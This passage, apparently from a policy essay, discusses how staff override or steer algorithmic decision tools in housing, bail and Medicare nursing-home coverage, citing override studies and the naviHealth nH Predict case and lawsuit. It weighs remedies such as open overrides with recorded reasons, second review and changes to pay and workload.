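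Next, the city has to find out whether the tool or the official was wrong. A second official who has not seen the scores should interview Ms Costa and decide whether she qualifies under the law, since running the tool again would only repeat its mistakes.

| What the second official finds | What the city should do |
|---|---|
| She provides ten hours of care and does not qualify | Change the decision and check the first official's other cases |
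| She provides ten hours, but the tool underrates carers | Keep the payment as an open override, fix the tool and find the carers it turned down |
| She really provides 21 hours | Keep the payment and add the evidence to the file |
| The form does not make clear what counts as care | Define it and reassess other applicants near the cut-off |

The city should then correct the decision and the record. It should restore the true answer but keep the false ones visible, with a note of who changed the answer and why. If it trains the next version of the tool on filed cases, it has to correct the training data too. If Ms Costa did not qualify, the law may determine whether she must repay the money, but the city has a weak moral claim to it because its own official falsified the form.

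After that, the city can deal with the cause. If many officials change the same answer, the question or its weight in the score is probably at fault. If the changes are most common in the busiest offices, the city may need more staff. If they become more common when a target is due, the city should change the target. If the European bank had only dismissed its worst offenders, their replacements would have faced the same lending targets and the same temptation.

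A deployer should discipline overseers only for deceit or for seeking private gain. Ms Costa's official deceived her employer, even though she did it for a client. A loan officer who hides a customer's debts to earn a fee has done something worse. The city should be more lenient if its official had no honest way to disagree. It should also investigate any manager who set an impossible target or ignored warnings.

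### Whether overrides improve decisions

The main remedy is an open override with a recorded reason. One argument for it is that people are more willing to use a tool if they can adjust its results. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, and paid them for accuracy. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

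Only 32 percent of people chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76 percent of those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73 percent of those who could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts. In a second study, of 816 people, 47 percent chose a model they could not change. About 70 percent chose one they could adjust, with little difference between limits of 10, 5 and 2 percentiles. In both studies, people who could adjust the model made smaller errors on average, because more of them used it.

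These participants could reject the model altogether, which staff with a required system cannot do, and they had no stake in any student's score. The results suggest that a small, open power to adjust might satisfy staff who mainly resent having no say. It would not satisfy a loan officer who gets paid only if the customer passes. Even a small adjustment gives staff a lot of power over cases near a cut-off. A housing official who may add two points cannot help an applicant on 40, but she can decide the case of one on 58.

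The evidence against overrides is that people often use them badly. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test increased the time new workers stayed by about 15 percent. Managers could ignore its recommendations, but among managers with similar applicants, those who ignored more of them hired people who left sooner. Data on output per hour from some of the firms did not support the explanation that these managers were choosing workers who were more productive while they stayed.

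*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges in a US city who decided whether to release defendants before trial. Nobody can see how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, so the paper develops a method to estimate it. It finds that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of the judges' overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

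These studies are a good reason not to assume that an experienced person's override is right. But they measure overrides against the outcomes the tools were meant to predict, and a judge or caseworker may have other legitimate aims. The results also depend on the tool and the staff. In Allegheny County, for example, call screeners compensated for faulty scores. None of these studies tested a language model.

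If a ban on overrides leads staff to steer the tool instead, it hides their judgement without improving it. When staff override the tool openly, the deployer can at least check the case. Suppose a city reassesses a sample of its overrides each year and finds that those for unpaid carers are usually right, while those for "general hardship" are no better than chance. It can then allow more overrides for carers and require a supervisor's approval for those based on general hardship.

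Staff may adapt by giving the same stock reason every time, as nurses did when they chose the first item on the menu. A strict limit on overrides, like Virginia's guideline of 15 percent, could also encourage steering once an official has reached it.

Other staff might never override the tool, because following it protects them from blame. Albright compared bail decisions made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, which is consistent with judges feeling less responsible for mistakes when the algorithm had agreed with them. A deployer that wants staff to override the tool when they disagree with it therefore has to assure them that it will not punish a reasonable override that turns out badly.

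### Length-of-stay targets at naviHealth

Permission to disagree does little good if staff suffer for disagreeing. The health insurer UnitedHealth owns naviHealth, which it renamed Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. naviHealth manages nursing-home care for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people.

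A naviHealth case manager enters a patient's diagnosis and answers questions such as how much help he needs to get to the toilet. A tool called nH Predict then compares him with six million earlier patients and estimates when he will be ready for discharge. The case manager can ask for more days, but a doctor at the company decides whether to stop paying.

Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents showing that the company gave case managers a target based on these estimates. In 2022 their patients' total days in care had to be within 3 percent of the tool's prediction, and in 2023 within 1 percent. If the tool predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, the 2023 target allowed them at most 101. Former employees said that case managers who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days.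 One, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, said the company fired her for missing her performance goals, including this one, and for late paperwork.

In internal messages from 2021, some staff complained that the company had stopped paying for patients they had marked as not ready to leave, including two who still needed antibiotics through a drip. A supervisor told them that one of the doctors "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing".

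UnitedHealth said that naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care or give employees incentives to do so, and that medical directors make these decisions using Medicare's criteria. A spokesperson added that the 1 percent target was one of several performance measures, and that supervisors looked into the reasons when someone missed it.

The documents are strong evidence that the target existed. The evidence that managers enforced it harshly is weaker because it comes mainly from a few former employees, one of whom the company had fired. But several of them thought the tool was useful and objected only to how managers applied it, which makes their account more credible.

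Ross and Herman do not report that anyone steered the tool, but the target gave case managers a reason to. Suppose a case manager thinks a patient needs five more days than the tool predicts. She may miss her target if she asks for them openly, but if she exaggerates how much help the patient needs, the tool may predict a longer stay, and she can get him the extra days and still meet the target.

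The target could also make the tool look more accurate than it was. Patients' stays would match its predictions partly because the company stopped paying on the predicted day. If the company added those stays to its database, later predictions would partly reflect the company's decisions to stop paying.

Outside pressure can also increase agreement without improving decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before their re-election votes, judges became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and how often defendants broke the rules before trial changed little.

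### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. One patient was Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026), the insurer stopped paying for his care after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year until he died. Potter explains that the often-quoted "90% error rate" is the complaint's figure for the share of challenged denials that patients overturned. By the same account, only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed, so, as with the Australian reviews, the figure cannot show how often the tool was wrong overall.

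A judge dismissed several of the claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and of the accompanying duty of good faith. Both depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over documents, going back to November 2017, on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommend care. The company must also produce documents about its internal AI review board, but not the tool's source code or data.

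UnitedHealth maintains that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions, and the court deferred that question. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (May 2026) gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other patients in a class action, and set a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. These dates may change, because in September the court let UnitedHealth amend its defence and asked both sides to propose new deadlines.

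### Other remedies

An override cannot remove a bonus or give staff more time, so a deployer may need other remedies too. These remedies all have drawbacks, and staff can adapt to them.

| Remedy | Main cost | How staff might adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else enters the answers | More staff, who know less about the client | Coach the client or brief the colleague |
| A second person reviews the result | Delay and more staff time | Exaggerate in advance, or check less because someone else will |
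| Pay does not depend on the result | Possibly less work done | Chase promotion or a high ranking instead |
| Staff can report faults without punishment | Time spent on mistaken reports | Report rules they dislike as faults |
| Staff check fewer cases | More errors in the unchecked cases | Move cases into the unchecked group |

Independent entry works best when the answers come from documents a stranger can read, such as a salary certificate or the exam papers that New York gave to teachers from other schools. It would work less well for the housing official, whose main evidence is her interview with the applicant, because a colleague who typed up her notes would copy any exaggeration in them.

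A second review can fail because the reviewer may not read the whole file, as the supervisor at naviHealth admitted. A reviewer needs time, evidence that does not come from the person whose decision is under review, and the power to refuse approval. Choosing cases at random would also help, because the Swiss loan officers knew in advance which ratings needed approval and seem to have inflated ratings in anticipation of a review.

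Changing how staff are paid can remove a motive to steer the system without adding another check. It may reduce output, although at the bank that paid loan officers by volume, the extra lending came with more defaults. Deployers should be equally careful about rewarding agreement with the tool. None of the naviHealth documents described a fee for each denial, but a target tied to the tool's prediction could still discourage staff from disagreeing with it.

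Reports of faults have to reach someone who can change the tool and does not profit from its mistakes. The naviHealth staff complained to a supervisor, who told them to keep documenting their cases as well as they could. The deployer should tell staff what it did about each report, or they will stop reporting faults.

Requiring fewer checks can strengthen oversight by giving staff time to do each one properly. One naviHealth case manager, who had 27 patients and 40 in one recent week, said it was impossible to do everything properly. Suppose a housing official has seven hours to check 40 applications, or about ten minutes each. If she checks only 12, she has 35 minutes for each. The office could choose applications within a few points of the cut-off on either side, plus a few at random from the rest so that staff cannot predict which cases will go unchecked.

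A deployer should usually change pay, targets and workload before it adds another check. Nurses used more workarounds when they had more patients, so a new check without extra time could lead to more false confirmations. A second reviewer is worth adding where a mistake could do serious harm or where staff still gain from a particular result.

### Whether to tolerate workarounds

Some managers would rather leave workarounds alone because they think workarounds keep a bad system running safely. In the short term, these managers can be right. A patient who has chewed his wristband still needs his medicine, and a hospital that punished every missed scan before replacing the wristbands would delay treatment.

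But when officials hide a workaround, the deployer doesn't learn why they needed it. Suppose the housing tool underrates 200 people who sleep outdoors, and officials quietly raise the scores of 60 of them. The other 140 still miss out, and the office has no sign that the original scores of the 60 were wrong. If the officials had used overrides, the office would have 60 documented examples of the fault. A deployer that needs a workaround should authorise it openly, record each use, and set a date for fixing the system. If it misses the date, a senior manager should have to sign the extension.

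The opposite objection is that any tolerance destroys equal treatment. In this example, 60 people got a place on the list and 140 with the same needs did not, depending on which official they met. The bail study strengthens this objection, because overrides that are no better than random treat people differently without making decisions more accurate.

When officials have a good reason to override the tool, the office should apply that reason to everyone it fits. If the office confirms that the tool underrates people who sleep outdoors, it should reassess the other 140 and change the scoring. It needs evidence first, which ICE does not seem to have had when it adjusted its risk tool to match supervisors' overrides. If the reason turns out to be wrong, the office should stop accepting it from any official. Forbidding overrides would treat all 200 alike, but still worse than equally needy people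 whom the tool scores correctly.
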